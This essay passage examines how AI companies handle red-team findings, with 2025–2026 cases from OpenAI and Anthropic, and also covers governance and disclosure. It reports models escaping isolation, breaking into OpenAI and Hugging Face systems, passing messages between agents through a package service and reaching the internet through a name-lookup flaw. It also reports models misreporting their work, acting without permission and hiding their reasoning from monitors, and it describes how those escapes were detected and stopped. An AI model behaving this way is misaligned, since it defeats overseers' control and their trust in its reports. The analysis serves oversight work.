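About two weeks before the GPT-4o update, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave some safety testers from months to days. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

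Both could be right. Automated tests can cover in an afternoon what would take people weeks, but somebody has to think of the questions first. Even the GPT-4o update did well on its automated tests. If a capability takes two months to find, testers who have one week will honestly report that they didn't find it.

### Models that companies held back

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but a less clear practical gain in finding them.

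Anthropic acted on its finding and presumably gave up some sales. But this bad news was unusual, because a company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling customers and investors how capable the model is. So the restriction is only moderate evidence of how Anthropic would treat a finding that made its product look worse.

OpenAI faced a finding of that sort in September 2026. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra by October, but internal tests showed that the model was in some ways worse than its predecessor. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that it was more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".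 Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called the decision a delay, but Zeff reported that OpenAI was dropping the release and would work on the safety of later models.

Deception was one of the problems that OpenAI had promised in 2025 to treat as a reason to block a launch. This suggests that the promise had some effect, although OpenAI was also under far more pressure by then. It announced the decision the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while its chief executive, Sam Altman, was calling for an industry slowdown. Waiting may also have hurt it less than usual. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that earlier that month OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because demand for Astra was straining its computing power. Still, Zeff called the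 decision a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety, and the company gave up a model that was better at long tasks and at writing.

### Two pauses in training

OpenAI also paused training twice in 2026. In July, during an internal test of hacking ability, its models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems belonging to the company Hugging Face. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had left messages in an internal service for storing software packages, and they used the same service to reach the internet. The main source of the problem was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so checks made only before a release would have come too late.

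Around the same time, OpenAI found early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, as it disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its main policy on severe risks, requires safeguards during the development of a model at that level, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was also moving resources to safety.

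The delay was short, and GPT-6 Astra was on sale by 11 September. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who had asked OpenAI to reconsider the release, was still waiting for answers at the end of the month. In May, OpenAI (2026) had called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), it admitted that its safety rules were outdated and said it was rewriting them. The new rules may well be stricter, but a company that rewrites the rules it is judged by just as a model approaches the top threshold should show outsiders both versions and explain each change.

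The second pause followed a smaller escape. On 20 September an agent in training used a flaw in the system that matches internet names to addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞, reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause and added two independent layers of blocking.

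OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into three stages in November. During research, the model stays in isolation. It then goes to employees, who use it for real work with access to the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. Finally, it goes to the public. At each step, both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review, and if the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or drop the release.

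OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. That alone wouldn't have helped much on 20 September if most of the two and a half hours was spent deciding what to do. The more useful change is that a job now stops automatically if the monitoring system detects that a model has reached the internet.

The table sorts the cases by what the company did with the bad news.

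| Case | Bad news | What the company did | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy in GPT-4o, before April 2025 | Staff had discussed the risk | Added no test for it to the release process | Ignored |
| Shorter testing at OpenAI, 2025 | Whatever longer tests would have found | Reportedly gave some testers only days | Restricted |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Experts thought its behaviour was slightly off | Launched it, then withdrew it | Overruled |
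| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Strong hacking ability | Limited it to selected organisations | Acted on |
| Hugging Face break-in and early tests of Astra, summer 2026 | Models escaped, and Astra might be "Critical" | Paused some training, then released Astra | Acted on, with a short delay |
| Escape of 20 September 2026 | An agent in training reached the internet | Paused training and evaluation of its top models | Acted on |
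| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | More deception, and acting without permission | Dropped the release | Acted on |

The later cases look better, and OpenAI's process probably improved. But the bad news was also harder to dismiss in 2026, when a model had broken into another company, than in 2025, when a few experts had a feeling about a model's tone.

### Product teams and enterprise teams

All the findings in the table concern particular models or the systems that contain them. The Defense Science Board described two kinds of red team, those that examine a product or project and those that examine the whole enterprise. A product team might ask how a shipyard could build six ships a year instead of five, while an enterprise team might ask whether a defence electronics company should merge with another, or whether a country's steel industry should grow or shrink. By the board's rough measure,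 a product team's subject involves one programme and less than half of the organisation, while an enterprise team's subject affects more than three-quarters of the organisation and may determine whether the organisation survives as a major player.

An operating executive or programme manager can sponsor a product team, but an enterprise team needs a chief executive, a cabinet secretary or a governing board as its sponsor, partly because senior leaders are often the problem and must change their behaviour or their jobs. The board warned that some leaders respond by "killing the messenger". Its example was an engineer on the team who has to challenge the chief engineer and will later return to working for them.

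An enterprise team also can't prove its conclusions about a company's next five years in advance, whereas a product team can show that a model deceives users by reproducing the conversation. The Defense Science Board therefore advised the team's leader and sponsor to make the consequences of failure clear, even if they couldn't say exactly what success would look like. It also wanted the team to keep challenging assumptions, especially about what other people would never do.

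At an AI company, a product team asks whether a new model is safe enough to release. An enterprise team would ask whether the company should train a more capable model, and what evidence would persuade the company to stop. The team would have to examine the common argument that if a careful company stops, a less careful one will build the same thing. That argument may be true, but people whose jobs depend on it being true are poorly placed to test it.

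The Defense Science Board mostly had in mind a chief executive who already wants change and needs help overcoming resistance. The enterprise team it describes gathers opposing views, but it also plans the change and manages the transition. An AI company's chief executive who wanted to build the next model could appoint such a team and get a good plan for building it. A team meant to question whether to build the model should report to the board of directors instead.

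### Who can question whether to build a model?

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, recommends what safeguards a model needs. Senior management can accept or reject its advice, and the board's safety and security committee oversees management's decisions. The group is close to the work and may know a lot about it. But it mainly considers how to make a model safe enough, and its members would have to criticise a strategy they help carry out.

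The board committee is a stronger candidate. OpenAI announced in 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. However, the committee depends on management for much of its information, and even a whole board may not be able to use its formal power. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within a week. That dispute did not begin with a test result, but any director considering halting the company's main work will remember it.

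Anthropic set up a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company. As Anthropic described it in 2023, the trust would eventually choose most of the company's directors. Choosing directors could affect the company's whole course, but it is a slow way to respond to a finding about next month's training run.

Some companies have tried to decide in advance how to respond to bad news. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before safeguards are ready. A rule like this is easier to agree on before anyone has spent money on the model, though the company can still rewrite it. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI went further and said companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run of this kind on their most advanced models.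 This would move the challenge from release to training, but it leaves open who reads the documentation and whether they can refuse to let training continue.

Outside critics are free to ask whether a company should build something, and they may have had some influence. In September, after widely shared warnings from former researchers, several resignations and news of the escapes, Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, Siddiqui reported. It is impossible to tell how much each mattered. OpenAI has also said it will advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, which would move part of the decision outside the company.

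In 2026, employees talking to a reporter came closest to doing an enterprise team's work. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely. Those with direct knowledge of what a release could mean feared that executives would put profits first.

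Two dozen anonymous sources can't show how common these views are at companies with thousands of employees, and people who are worried may be more willing to talk. But the sources described specific failures, such as models that hide their reasoning or give the people monitoring them a false account of it. If they are right, a clean test result is weaker evidence than it used to be, because the model may have shown the testers what they wanted to see.

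OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security. It also rejected the idea that a model is safe as long as it stays inside the company, a position that the break-in at Hugging Face supports.

No AI company has publicly described a standing group with the staff, access and authority to argue against building the company's next model. Employees have much of the knowledge this requires but no mandate to do it, and they risk their jobs if they speak publicly. A board could give that mandate to a few employees and to outsiders who own no shares, and promise to answer their report in writing.

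### Red teaming as reassurance

A company may benefit from having a red team even if it doesn't act on the findings. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, argue that red teaming also reassures the public, governments and financial stakeholders. OpenAI, for example, featured its red teaming prominently when it announced its video generator Sora in early 2024. Gillespie and colleagues also report that others go further and call the practice "security theater". All four writers work at Microsoft Research, but they drew on their studies of related work and used no internal information about Microsoft.

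They also point out that companies have strong reasons to want the tests to work. Business customers want chatbots that behave predictably, and a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for a false statement by its customer service chatbot. A company that tests only for show may lose those customers. This argument works best for faults that customers notice and dislike. Many users liked the flattering GPT-4o, and a company's customers may never notice that its model could help a stranger build a weapon.

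Whether the reassurance is justified depends a good deal on what the company does with bad results. Suppose that 20 of every 100 new models are unsafe, and that tests catch 16 of those 20 with no false alarms. If the company withholds every model that fails, it releases 84, of which 4 are unsafe, or about 5%. If it releases half of the failed models anyway, it releases 92, of which 12 are unsafe, or 13%. If it releases them all, 20% are unsafe, the same as with no testing. In all three cases, the company could truthfully say that a red team had tested every model. A cancelled release like GPT-6.1 Astra's therefore gives the public better evidence than another announcement that testing took place.

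### What companies disclose

AI companies can reply that they disclose far more than armed forces do. OpenAI describes its safety testing for big launches in public documents called system cards. Most military red teams could never do this, because a list of a submarine's weaknesses would help an enemy. Secrecy was harder to justify for Paul Van Riper's memo on Millennium Challenge, yet the public waited 22 years to see part of it. OpenAI published its account of the GPT-4o failure within a week of withdrawing the update.

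The reply is fair, but a system card accompanies a launch, so it is of little help with a model that a company keeps for its own staff. Companies also choose when to disclose. *OpenAI Scraps Rollout of New Model over Safety Concerns* (lamplighter, 2026) quotes a BBC report that incidents involving OpenAI's models in June 2026 did not become public until late September. Under OpenAI's current policy, any employee can propose an incident for publication, and the company also looks for incidents itself. If people disagree about publishing, the Safety Advisory Group decides, so the company's leaders ultimately decide whether outsiders hear about its failures.

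The public record therefore can't show how often companies ignore their testers. A company has good reason to announce that it cancelled a release for safety, but if it overruled a warning and no visible harm followed, outsiders would probably never hear of it. The experts' doubts about GPT-4o are public because millions of people saw the update fail and OpenAI then chose to mention them. OpenAI also takes up more of the table than Anthropic partly because it has published more about its own failures, which shouldn't count against it. Outside evaluators who already work inside a company could help by publishing each year how many models failed a safety test and how many of those the company released anyway.
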